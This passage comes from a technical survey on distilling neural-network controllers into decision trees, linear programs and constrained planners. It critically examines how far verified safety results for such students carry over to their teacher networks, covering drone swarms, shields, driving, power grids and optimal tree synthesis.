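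The capture figures also seem inconsistent. One property requires at least three captures with a probability of 70%, and another requires the capture of all targets within 200 steps with a probability of 50%. With three targets and runs of 200 steps, both properties describe the same event. Yet the paper reports that the model meets the 70% requirement but captures all targets in only 43.8% of runs. The network's 48.2% is similarly hard to reconcile with its reported task success rate of 73.8%.

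A more basic problem is that the tree model differs from both the plain tree and the network. Unlike the plain tree, it has noise at its leaves and uses estimated neighbours instead of real ones. When Farooq and Iqbal removed the noise, the probability of keeping separation rose from 97.2% to 97.6%, so most of the 0.6-point gap to the network came from noise they had added. Their discussion contradicts this test by putting the effect of the noise below 0.1 points. Copying errors, leaf noise and errors in the neighbour model may also cancel each other out, and the table shows only their combined effect. Simulating the trees themselves would have helped to separate these effects, but the paper reports no such simulations.

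Farooq and Iqbal try to calculate the most that errors in the neighbour model could add to the collision probability. They take 0.08 percentage points as the largest error for one pair, multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven, and get 1.68 points. They write that this leaves the total well below the 1% threshold, but 1.68 is already above 1. Adding it to their estimate of 0.41% would allow a collision probability of about 2.1%. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because 0.08 points is how much the total for the team, not the figure for one pair, changed in a test that halved the calibration data. But one test cannot establish the largest possible error, so the paper has no valid worst case for this step.

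### Where the disagreements fall

The tree and the network differ less on safety than on most other measures, which Farooq and Iqbal attribute to where the two disagree. Only 7% of their disagreements occur within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a collision. Most (68%) occur in crowded regions, where a drone has at least three others within message range.

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often drones are in such states. If drones spend 7% of their time within two cells of each other, the tree is no more reliable there than elsewhere. If five drones were scattered over the grid at random, each would have another within two cells about 11% of the time, and a share of 7% would mean that disagreement is somewhat rarer than average at close range. This is only a rough comparison, because trained drones avoid collisions and head for the same targets.

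The tree and the network disagree in 2.1% of states, and 7% of those disagreements, or about 0.15% of all states, occur close to another drone. Five drones make 1,000 decisions in a full run, so one or two of those decisions would be disagreements close to another drone. Only two or three runs in a thousand contain a collision, so most of these disagreements must be harmless. Their location alone does not explain why, but perhaps both actions avoid the other drone.

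### What the tree adds

The simulations that confirm that the tree's safety carries over to the network also make the tree less necessary, because they are the best evidence that the network is safe. About 20 of the network's 10,000 runs contained a collision, which is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its collision probability is at most about 0.3%. This estimate doesn't require a tree, leaf noise or a neighbour model. The agreement rate could not have replaced it, because the worst-case bound that Farooq and Iqbal derive from 97.9% agreement over 200 steps does not rule out any failure probability.

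A tree would be more valuable where simulation is impractical. Confirming by simulation that a failure occurs less than once in a million runs takes millions of runs, while a model checker can compute very small probabilities directly. But engineers then couldn't use simulation to confirm that the tree's safety carries over to the network either. A gap of 0.1 percentage points between the two failure probabilities, which is harmless when the limit is 1%, would be a thousand times a limit of one in a million.

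Farooq and Iqbal also mention the advantage that an engineer can change the starting positions in the PRISM model, for example by putting all the drones in one corner, and repeat the check without training new trees. The new result would hold for the tree model, but the engineer would have to measure agreement again before applying it to the network, because the 97.9% comes from runs with random starts.

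The tree was the more dangerous policy here, but in other cases it can be the network, as it was with Jain and colleagues' Turtlebot. An engineer who took the proof about their tree ensembles as a proof about their network would have deployed a robot that drives into obstacles.

Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge several of these limitations. They write that they verify a probabilistic abstraction, not the networks themselves, and they do not claim that its results are guaranteed to be conservative. They also recommend monitoring the drones in operation. For stronger guarantees, they propose interval models, which replace each estimated probability with a range. PRISM would then compute the worst case over these ranges. They expect the collision bound to rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still under the limit, and the check to take two to three times as long.

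Interval models would account for the sampling error in the neighbour estimates, but they would not by themselves make the result a proof about the network, because the network's disagreements with the tree depend on the state. Suppose the network disagrees with a leaf in 3% of that leaf's states, and these are exactly the states where another drone is approaching. A model that applies a disagreement rate of 2% to 5% throughout the leaf would badly underestimate the danger, because the network disagrees every time in those states.

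### Converting the network exactly

The tree's safety carries over to the network if the two never disagree. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) construct such a tree from the network's weights, without training data. They propose verifying the tree and leaving the network in control, as the second view recommends.

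Their method applies to fully connected ReLU networks that choose from a finite list of actions. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we know which units have a positive sum, the score of every action is a linear function of the state. The upper part of the tree therefore determines which units are positive, and the tests below it compare the scores of the actions. Each leaf holds the action with the highest score.

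Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, a single hidden unit and three actions. The hidden unit outputs x₁ if x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. The three actions score 0.001, 0 and the output of the hidden unit, and the lowest-numbered action wins a tie. The resulting tree is:

```
Is x₁ > 0?
 ├── no:   action 1
 └── yes:  is x₁ > 0.001?
            ├── no:   action 1
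            └── yes:  action 3
```

Both tests here use a single input, but a test usually involves a weighted sum of all the inputs. If each test also passes the sum through a smooth function, researchers call the tree a soft decision tree. In this version, every state still follows one path to one action. But the leaves are regions with slanted edges, so checkers that rely on boxes cannot use them directly, and people will find the tree harder to read.

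With n hidden units there are 2ⁿ combinations of positive and zero outputs, but many cannot occur. Before the algorithm adds a branch, it solves a linear program to check whether any state can reach that branch. Chang and colleagues prove that the finished tree chooses the network's action in every state. Any closed-loop property of the tree therefore also holds for the network, and the agreement rate is 100% on every distribution of states.

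They also prove that the tree's size grows only polynomially with the width of the network if the numbers of inputs, layers and actions stay fixed, but the exponent depends on the number of inputs. For a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound on the tree's size by 256 with the four inputs of cart-pole, and by about 270 million with 14 inputs, the number each drone observes. These are worst cases, and all the networks in the experiments took less than a minute to convert. The drones' networks would need a different method because they also use attention and memory.

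Chang and colleagues then compared how long the same solver takes to verify a network and its tree. Their first method encodes the whole run at once, as Bastani and colleagues did for toy Pong. For mountain car, they used a network with one hidden unit and its three-leaf tree. Verification exceeded the limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for runs longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. For cart-pole, the solver could not verify any network or tree within the limit for runs longer than 10 steps.

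Their other method computes the reachable states one or two steps at a time and encloses them in a rectangle before it continues. This made runs of 200 steps feasible for mountain car, where the tree was up to 21 times faster to verify than the network. For cart-pole, with runs of 25 steps, the tree was up to twice as fast to verify. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units in one mountain-car example and one or two layers of 8 units for cart-pole. The mountain-car check also covered only runs in which the car starts at rest at a position between −0.11 and −0.10.

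An exact tree settles whether safety carries over, but a checker still has to follow the closed loop, which remains slow. The speed-up may also be smaller in practice, because Chang and colleagues used their own solver and left comparisons with the leading verification tools to future work. Exact trees have not displaced approximate ones. Three years later, Farooq and Iqbal still used ordinary trees for their drones. Exact conversion produces trees with slanted tests, which they note might agree better with the networks but would complicate the translation to PRISM.

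### Distilling a policy together with a model

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) use a student that only approximates the network, but they measure the error of the model in which they check the student. Their method learns this model from runs of the network, so it suits systems whose equations are unknown.

The method trains an encoder, a transition model and a student together. The encoder, itself a neural network, assigns each state a code from a finite list, with 512 codes for cart-pole and 16,384 for a simulated moon lander. Part of the code records whether the state is bad, so a safe state and a bad one never share a code. The transition model gives the probability of moving from one code to another under each action. The student chooses an action from the code alone. A checker can compute the student's failure probability in the finite model, so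 the student is simple enough to serve the same purpose as a decision tree, though it isn't one.

The method is named after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between outcomes, and how far, to turn one probability distribution into another. Training reduces this distance between the network's behavior in the real system and the student's behavior in the learned model.

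To measure the model's error, let the student run in the real system. At each step, compare the model's probabilities for the next code with the true ones. The average difference is the transition loss L, where 0 means that the model is exact. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, had already derived bounds that turn such losses into guarantees. In the form used by Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, the bound is

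average of |V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ γL / (1 − γ),

where V(s) is the probability of an event from state s in the real system, V′(s) is the same probability in the model, and the average runs over the states that the student visits. Both probabilities are discounted, so an event after t steps counts only γᵗ. Engineers can estimate L from ordinary runs. By a formula in the 2024 paper, about 15,000 steps are enough for an upper limit that exceeds the estimate by only 0.01, with 95% confidence.

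With γ = 0.99, as in the 2023 experiments, the bound is 99 times L.

| System | Codes | Transition loss L | Bound (99 × L) | Failure probability in the model (discounted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 3.2% |
| Mountain car | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0% |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.2% |
| Moon lander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 7.0% |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 3.5% |

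Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so none of these bounds rules anything out. A useful bound would need a loss well below 0.01, but the lowest loss here is 0.13. The model may be much more accurate than the bound implies. Discounting also makes the failure probabilities look smaller than they are, since a failure after 200 steps counts only 13% as much as an immediate one.

Even a tight bound would not help engineers who want to keep the network, because it applies only to the student. The network needs the full state to choose an action, but the learned model contains only codes, so nobody can use the model to check the network. Delgrange and colleagues therefore stress that the student has to perform about as well as the network, and in their experiments it generally did. They found it laborious to copy networks that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for some simulated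 robots. Their method in effect closes the gap between the student and the model used to check it, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to install the student, as on the first view.

Later research on learned models cites this work, including *Deep SPI* (2025) and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026). The 2024 paper is a direct sequel and no longer uses a teacher. Its algorithm trains the simple policy and the learned model together, so there is no second policy for safety to carry over to.

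Delgrange and colleagues tested the new algorithm on an agent that has to cross a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries. They trained one policy for each exit direction, and a planner chose among these policies using success probabilities from the learned models. The transition losses were still between 0.48 and 0.78. In a grid of nine rooms where the agent had three lives, the model predicted a discounted success probability of 0.43, but simulations gave 0.01. The paper describes the predicted and observed values as close, but the predictions were too high in all five settings.

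## View three: a student can be made safer than its teacher

Supporters of the third view think that some differences between a tree and the network it copies are improvements, and that an engineer can design the tree to make them likely. An engineer who uses the tree as a stand-in for the network, by contrast, wants the two to differ as little as possible. The Turtlebot ensembles of Jain and colleagues were safer than their network by coincidence, and supporters of the third view want to achieve that result by design.

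The argument for this view starts with the limits on what a simple policy can express. Suppose a network balances a pole well but pushes the wrong way in a small region of states that it rarely met in training. A student whose push is a weighted sum of the pole's angle and angular velocity has only two weights, so it cannot push wrongly in that region and correctly everywhere else. If it fits the network's usual behavior well, it will not copy the mistake.

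Safety is also often easier to achieve than good performance. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear policy could stand up but, unlike one with a well-trained network, never learned to walk efficiently. If the robot only has to avoid falling, standing is enough. A student can therefore be safe even if it would be a poor replacement for the network.

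The weak point in the argument is that a simple student may also lose the network's good decisions. If it is too simple to copy the network's wrong pushes in a few unusual states, it may also be too simple to copy an unusual push that saves a leaning pole. Simplicity alone doesn't determine which policy is safer, because when the two disagree, the effect depends on where each action leads. The best evidence that a student can be made safer than its teacher comes from students with a safety requirement built in.

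### A verified program that overrides the network

Zhu and colleagues' student is a short program that computes its action from the state by simple arithmetic. In their main example, an inverted pendulum starts with its angle η and angular velocity ω both between −20 and 20 degrees (per second, for the velocity), and neither may reach 90. The program has the form

P(η, ω) = θ₁η + θ₂ω,

and the algorithm has to find θ₁ and θ₂.

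The algorithm begins with both coefficients at zero and lets the program control the pendulum. Each safe state in a run scores −(P(s) − π(s))², where P(s) is the program's action and π(s) is the network's, so closer actions score higher. Each unsafe state scores a large negative constant. The algorithm then picks a random direction, shifts the two coefficients slightly forwards and backwards along it, runs both versions, and moves the coefficients towards the version with the better score. After many rounds it arrives at −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls.

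The states come from the student's own runs, as in DAgger, but the penalty on unsafe states is new. The penalty makes a safe program more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so the next stage is a search for a proof that the program is safe.

The proof uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every start state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves once it is inside. Zhu and colleagues describe this set with a polynomial E that satisfies three conditions:

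- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s;
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s;
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

Every run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so no run, however long, can reach an unsafe state. The user limits the degree of the polynomial, usually to four, and a solver searches for suitable coefficients.

If the solver finds no invariant, the program may still be safe, but its safety is unproven. The algorithm then halves the region of start states around a chosen point and fits a new program to the smaller region, repeating this until a proof succeeds. It stores the program with its invariant and looks for a start state that no stored invariant covers. Zhu and colleagues call this state a counterexample, although it need not lead to a failure. The algorithm repeats the process from there until the stored invariants together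 cover all start states.

One example is a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, x and y. The start states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and neither variable may go beyond ±5. The first program, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that excluded the start state (2.249, 2). From that state the algorithm found a second program, 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant covered the remaining start states. The finished student applies the first program inside the first invariant and the second program elsewhere. It resembles a tree with two leaves, except that its one test is a curved boundary instead of a threshold on a single feature.

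The search can in principle go on forever, because the regions may keep shrinking. In the experiments, it succeeded on all 15 systems, took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes, and produced programs with one to four rules.

Because this proof does not cover the network, Zhu and colleagues use the program as a shield, which monitors the network while it runs and makes three moves at each step:

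1. Use the equations of motion to predict the state that the network's action would lead to.
2. If that state lies inside the invariant, carry out the network's action.
3. Otherwise, carry out the program's action.

The system starts inside the invariant, and the program's action always keeps it there. The combination of network and program is therefore provably safe, whatever the network does within the invariant.

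The researchers ran each network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, which makes five million decisions per system. Seven networks never failed, and the shield never overrode them. The other eight did fail:

| System | Failures of the network alone | Overrides by the shield | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
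| Pendulum (23° limit) | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented all of these failures. In all eight systems, the program is proven to satisfy a safety property that the network violated in simulation. This is much stronger evidence than the Turtlebot result, because the method was designed to produce it. But it doesn't show that copying a network into a simple form makes it safer, because the search penalized unsafe states and the algorithm kept only programs that passed the check.

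Zhu and colleagues keep the network because, as the last two columns show, the program took longer to bring each of the 15 systems to rest, and almost three times as long for cart-pole. The network also helped them find the program. When they limited the push on the pendulum to a narrow range and trained a linear controller directly on reward, they never obtained a safe one, but imitating a network quickly produced one.

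A shield can also enforce a limit that the network never learned. When the pendulum's limit was tightened from 90 to 30 degrees, the original network exceeded it 41 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented every violation by overriding the network 414 times, which was fewer than one in 10,000 decisions.

Overrides are sometimes more common. In the platoon of eight cars, the network often repeated an unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield stepped in several times in a row. For the oscillator, 26% of the overrides were unnecessary because the penalty had made the program too cautious. For the pendulum, the shield overrode the network 65 times in the main experiment but 40,542 times in a separate test with an invariant of the same degree, and the paper does not explain the difference.

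The guarantee depends on the equations of motion because both the proof and the prediction at every step use them. The method allows for disturbances up to a limit, but a larger error could let an unsafe action through.

### Driving students with built-in constraints

Hartmann and Naghizadeh build the safety requirement into the student. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), they start from two neural driving policies, one small and one large, that learned by driving among copies of themselves in a simulator. Each student keeps most of its teacher's layers but replaces the last one with a model predictive controller, which plans the best movements for the next second, carries out only the first, and then plans again. The remaining layers give the controller its targets and set the weight of each.

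The planner also has constraints. Two straight lines per planned step mark the edges of the road, and an ellipse surrounds each of the four nearest vehicles. The planner models these vehicles as keeping their present speed and direction. The researchers trained the students with DAgger. The students are not simple, because they still contain most of the teacher's network. Their results can therefore help show whether constraints make a student safer, but they provide little evidence about simplicity.

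Hartmann and Naghizadeh trained two other kinds of student, an ordinary network and a planner without road or vehicle constraints, to separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of copying. They trained nine students of each kind for each teacher. The failure rate is the sum of the collision rate and the rate of leaving the road, both per vehicle. CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo are collections of driving scenes, and neither the teachers nor the students trained on Waymo.

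| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small teacher** | 0.245 | 0.181 | 0.298 |
| Network student | 0.226 | 0.205 | 0.299 |
| Planner without constraints | 0.224 | 0.220 | 0.280 |
| Planner with constraints | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| **Large teacher** | 0.052 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| Network student | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Planner without constraints | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| Planner with constraints | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.046 |

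On CARLA, the constrained student had a failure rate of 0.180, compared with 0.245 for its small teacher. The students without constraints showed about a third of this improvement, so the constraints probably account for the rest. On nuPlan, copying the small teacher raised the failure rate from 0.181 to 0.205 in the network student and 0.220 in the unconstrained planner, and the constraints only offset this increase. The students may have done worse on nuPlan because they learned only from CARLA maps, while the teachers trained on both CARLA and nuPlan maps.

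The students of the large teacher roughly matched it on CARLA and nuPlan. A policy that already drives well rarely triggers the constraints, so they have little to correct. The constraints helped more on the unfamiliar Waymo scenes, where the constrained student left the road less often. It reached as many goals as its teacher, so it did not become safer by driving less. However, each teacher is a single trained policy, so small differences from the teacher are less certain than the differences among the students.

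All these rates were measured in simulated driving, and none is a proof of safety. The constraints are soft, so the planner may break one, accepting a penalty, when it finds no better plan. Hard constraints would leave it with no plan in some situations, such as just before an unavoidable crash. The ellipses are only approximate when vehicles cross at an angle. The planner also gets the exact map and vehicle positions from the simulator.

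Adding constraints can make a policy more dangerous. When the researchers added them to a student already trained without them, its failure rate on a set of CARLA scenes rose from 0.045 to 0.135 with constraints for road edges alone, and to 0.307 with constraints for vehicles as well. An early version of the student trained with constraints still failed at a rate of 0.110, because it learned to weight its own targets so heavily that the penalty for breaking a constraint was small by comparison. The researchers then fixed the total weight on the targets and let the student vary the importance of each planned step, which lowered the rate to 0.050.

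### A tree that outlasts its teacher

Dmitruka and Freivalds trained students that kept a simulated power grid running longer than the network they copied, even without a safety constraint. The grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. The network trained for 200,000 steps and learned to relieve overloaded lines by switching connections. For each heavily loaded state in the dataset, the researchers sampled three actions from the network's probabilities. They fitted a tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees.

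They tested every policy on the same 100 scenarios, each up to three weeks long.

| Policy | Reached one week | Reached two weeks | Reached three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Network | 72 | 53 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 |
| Random forest | 85 | 72 | 59 |

The gap between 37 and 59 is too large to be a likely accident of which scenarios came up. But all the results come from one trained network, and Dmitruka and Freivalds note that it was only partly trained. They offer three explanations for why its students did better:

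- The network still chose partly at random and sometimes picked a poor action where several had similar probabilities. The students always take the same action in the same state.
- The training data contained only heavily loaded states, so the students spent their capacity on the decisions that matter.
- Trees are well suited to yes-or-no facts about which element connects to which part of a substation, and these facts may be a better guide than the line loads on which the network mainly relied.

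Randomness may have caused many of the network's failures. At the end of training, the entropy of its choices was about 1.40, roughly the same as choosing evenly among four actions. If this randomness made it fail many scenarios, the network would also have improved by always taking its most probable action, and less of the improvement could be credited to the tree. The paper reports no test of this, and none that separates the other two explanations.

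Surviving longer is a safety improvement if the only bad state is a blackout. The failure probability over three weeks falls from about 63% to 41%, which is still far too high for a real grid. The result is much weaker evidence about other safety properties, because the paper does not count overloads, such as the tree's brief one above 120%, for either policy. A policy that keeps the grid running longer also has more time to overload a line, so a fair comparison would need the number of overloads per day of operation. Dmitruka and Freivalds do not present the tree as certified for safety, and recommend filters that block dangerous actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

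### A tree with a language model as its teacher

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) give the student a way to discard its teacher's bad decisions. Their simulated warehouse robot has a planner that avoids obstacles, but the robot may get stuck behind one missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor decides whether the robot should find a new route, wait, turn, resume its route, call a human or carry on.

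The teacher is GPT-6 Luna, a large language model. The decision tree provides the answer if it has a trusted rule for the situation. Otherwise the language model does, and its answer can become a new rule. A rule counts as trusted once the teacher has given the same answer in two separate episodes. Zhu and colleagues' shield reverses this order, with the network in control until the simple program takes over. In the tree system, the opaque language model handles unfamiliar situations, so those situations have no verified fallback.

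After each episode, the simulator replays it with one recovery action left out. If the robot then fails or arrives clearly later, the action was necessary. If the robot does just as well or better, the action was unnecessary or harmful. A rule that mostly produces such actions loses its trusted status, and the language model has to answer again.

The teacher gave the tree a rule to wait for any moving pedestrian on the route. The rule looked successful because pedestrians usually walk on and the robot then moves again. The replays showed that the robot would usually have arrived sooner without waiting, and the tree dropped the rule by the sixth episode in all three training runs. But when Ceder and colleagues sent the robot through the same layout repeatedly, the language model sometimes retaught the tree a rule it had already dropped.

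After 200 training layouts, the researchers ran the tree without the language model on 20 new ones. It reached the goal, or correctly called for help, in 18.3 of them on average, compared with 16.3 for the language model alone and 18 for handwritten rules. The replays explain little of the tree's advantage over the language model, because trees trained without replays also got 18 right. Speed may explain some of it, because the language model's decisions took effect about 1.6 seconds after the report they were based on, while the tree's took effect at the next control step.

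These results measure getting unstuck more than safety. The language model had one collision in 60 runs and the tree had none, a difference too small to support any conclusion. The planner is mainly responsible for avoiding collisions.

### When the teacher's reward stands in the way

Xiong and Jagannathan, two of Zhu's co-authors, later objected to using distilled programs as shields. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they argue that distillation yields a verifiable controller only if the teacher's goals fit well with safety. A network is usually rewarded for other things too, and a student that imitates it picks up behavior that serves those goals.

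Xiong and Jagannathan tested this on a pendulum that must stay above the horizontal. One network earned reward only for safety, while the other also earned reward for keeping the pendulum moving faster than a set speed. They distilled 50 linear controllers under each reward and checked them with Zhu and colleagues' tool.

| The teacher's reward | Distilled controllers that passed |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 35 of 50 |
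| Safety and constant motion | 0 of 50 |

The likely reason is that near the upright position, a linear controller almost always makes a swing either die out or grow. If a network always keeps the pendulum moving, a copy of it will tend to make the swings grow until the pendulum leaves any safe region.

A controller that fails the check may still be safe. The 50 controllers in each group also imitate the same network, so another network might give different counts. Zhu and colleagues' full method can also combine several linear rules when one is not enough. Still, a drop from 35 to zero on such a simple system is a serious concern, because most useful networks have goals besides safety.

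Xiong and Jagannathan respond by building the shield without a teacher. They use linear quadratic regulators, a simpler form of the iLQR method that Bastani and colleagues chose as the teacher for their stable cart-pole tree. These regulators are designed only to keep the system steady. Xiong and Jagannathan generate a varied set of them, search for a sequence that provably keeps the system safe, and use the network for the other goals while this shield is in place.

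Their method verified a system with 896 state variables. They also compared it with the 2019 tool on 20 systems, and the tool found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of them. Their method applies only to linear systems with limited noise, or to linear approximations whose error stays within the same limit, and the runs they checked lasted at most 1,000 steps.

Giving up the teacher can also lead to more overrides. Zhu and colleagues expected few because their program resembled the network, and a regulator that ignores the network has no such resemblance. Xiong and Jagannathan address this by keeping the shield active during training, so that the network learns to work within its limits. The network then earned more reward than one trained without a shield on 19 of the 23 systems with printed results. This is little help to someone who already has a finished network and wants a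 safe student of it, but they can keep the student and retrain it on the counterexamples that a checker finds.

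## View four: fit the tree to the safety property, not to the teacher

Supporters of the fourth view question whether engineers should train a small tree to match a network at all. A tree with eight leaves has only seven tests. Imitation places them to match the teacher's choices as closely as possible, but the engineer wants them placed to keep the system out of bad states. The network's policy may also be needlessly complicated. If a simpler policy meets the same specification, imitation will find it only by luck, because the training data record only what the network does.

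*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to leave a maze with a slippery floor. The best policy takes 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest tree that represents it has depth 4, so some states pass through four tests. Another policy takes 13.3 steps on average, and a tree of depth 2 represents it exactly. An engineer who can accept an average of half a step more gets a tree with at most three tests in total, instead of up to fifteen.

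A depth-2 copy of the best policy would have to get some decisions wrong. VIPER's weights are meant to limit the damage, but they measure how much harm a mistake does if the teacher takes over afterwards. A small tree has to make the later decisions itself, so the weights would not necessarily lead to the second policy.

### Computing the best tree of a given size

Vos and Verwer's method, OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), finds the tree of limited size that earns the most reward, without a teacher. It builds on a standard way of solving a Markov decision process by linear programming. For every state s and action a, a variable x(s, a) records how often the policy takes a in s, where a visit after t steps counts only γᵗ. The program is:

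maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all s and a,

so that for every s: Σₐ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s′, a, s) · x(s′, a), summed over all s′ and a.

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The constraint requires the policy to leave each state as often as it enters.

On its own, this program finds the best policy of any kind. Vos and Verwer add yes-or-no variables for the threshold test at each node and the action at each leaf. They also add constraints that assign each state to the leaf it reaches and set x(s, a) to zero for every action except that leaf's. A commercial solver then searches for the best solution to the resulting mixed-integer linear program. The solver also keeps an upper bound on the reward that any tree of that size could achieve. When the best tree so far reaches this bound, it is provably optimal.

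The frequencies x(s, a) depend on the tree. If the tree never reaches a state, the frequencies for that state are zero, and the action chosen there does not affect the total. Adding a test just to set that action would therefore not improve the total.

Vos and Verwer compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 tasks, with trees of depth 3. They gave VIPER an exactly optimal teacher, so a poor teacher cannot explain its results. A score of 0 is as good as acting at random, and 1 is as good as the best policy of any size. These are six of the tasks:

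| Task | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Over all 13 tasks, OMDT scored higher on eight, the same on three and lower on two. It proved its tree optimal on seven.

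In the larger frozen lake, imitation wastes nodes. An agent crosses a grid from one corner to a goal and must avoid holes in the ice, but it often slips sideways. The optimal teacher frequently passes through the right-hand part of the grid. VIPER's tree has leaves for that part, although its own runs never go there, and it lacks the tests it needs to avoid holes on the left. This may be partly because VIPER's dataset keeps the teacher's states from the first round along with the states it collects from its own trees' runs.

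Part of the gap between the two methods comes from the greedy tree learner rather than from imitation. In the XOR task, the right action depends on two features jointly, a pattern that greedy learners such as CART are known to be bad at finding. OMDT found an optimal depth-3 tree for this task, so a better way of fitting a tree to the teacher's actions would have done just as well. The experiment compares imitation by a greedy learner with direct optimisation by an exhaustive one, so it does not separate the effect of imitation from the effect of greedy search.

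### From reward to a specification

OMDT also maximises discounted return, not safety. In the usual version of frozen lake, only reaching the goal earns a reward, so an agent that falls into a hole and one that never arrives both earn nothing. Discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. The tree with the highest return may therefore take a short path beside a hole even when a longer, safer one exists.

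Andriushchenko and colleagues' program, dtPaynt, can instead maximise the probability of reaching a chosen set of target states. If a run can reach the target only by avoiding the bad states, this comes close to fitting the tree to a safety property. For each set of trees, the program first finds the best policy that the choices in the set allow, even if no single tree represents it. If that policy does not beat the best tree so far, the program discards the set. Otherwise, Z3 checks whether some tree in the set represents the policy. If none does, the program splits the set and examines each part.

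On 11 larger models, with 20 minutes per search, OMDT never found a better tree than dtPaynt at any depth up to 8. On 10 smaller models, the two did about equally well. Andriushchenko and colleagues used discounted rewards because OMDT supports no other kind. Their results therefore show that such searches can scale further, but not that the trees are safer. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) fit trees to each state's computed risk of a safety violation, but these trees explain a shield's decisions and do not control the system.

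### Searching with only a simulator

OMDT and dtPaynt both need a complete model with every transition probability. The method in *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) needs only a simulator that runs a tree from a given start state and a function that evaluates the run, but the system must be deterministic and have a finite set of actions. The search optimises the safety property directly. For cart-pole, it looks for the tree that longest keeps the cart within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12 degrees of upright, up to 10,000 steps.

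The algorithm goes through possible trees from the smallest to the largest. It takes thresholds from a fixed grid, which makes the number of trees finite. With p possible tests and k actions, a tree shape with n tests allows

pⁿ · kⁿ⁺¹

different trees. If each of cart-pole's four features has ten thresholds, then p = 40 and k = 2. Three tests allow about a million trees, and seven allow about 42 trillion.

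To cope with these numbers, the algorithm skips trees whose runs it can already predict. Suppose a tree's only test is whether the pole's angle is at least 1 degree, and the smallest angle that passed during the run was 2.3 degrees. With a threshold of 2 degrees, every state in the run would take the same branch and the run would be identical, so the algorithm goes straight to 3 degrees. It also abandons a run once the tree can no longer beat the best one so far, and neither shortcut can make it miss a better tree.

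For cart-pole trees of depth 2 and 100 start states, the algorithm had to run only 88,000 of 2.2 million trees, which took 1.3 seconds. At depth 3, with each feature's range divided into ten values, it ran 334 million trees on average and took about 24 minutes. An exhaustive search soon becomes impossible for larger trees or many more features.

The algorithm scores each tree by its worst run, not its average, and guarantees that no other tree of the permitted size, with thresholds from the grid, scores better from the given start states than the one it returns. But a tree that balances the pole from 100 start states may still drop it from another one. A negative result applies beyond the tested states, because if no tree in the search space meets the specification from those 100, none can meet it from every state in a range that contains them. The engineer then needs a larger tree or a finer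 grid.

### VESPA: turning failed checks into training data

In VESPA, König and colleagues cover a continuous range of start states by combining their box-based checker with further training. The method starts from a finished tree that has failed the check and repeats four steps:

1. Follow the boxes of reachable states, and record the tree's action for each box, until one leaves the safe region.
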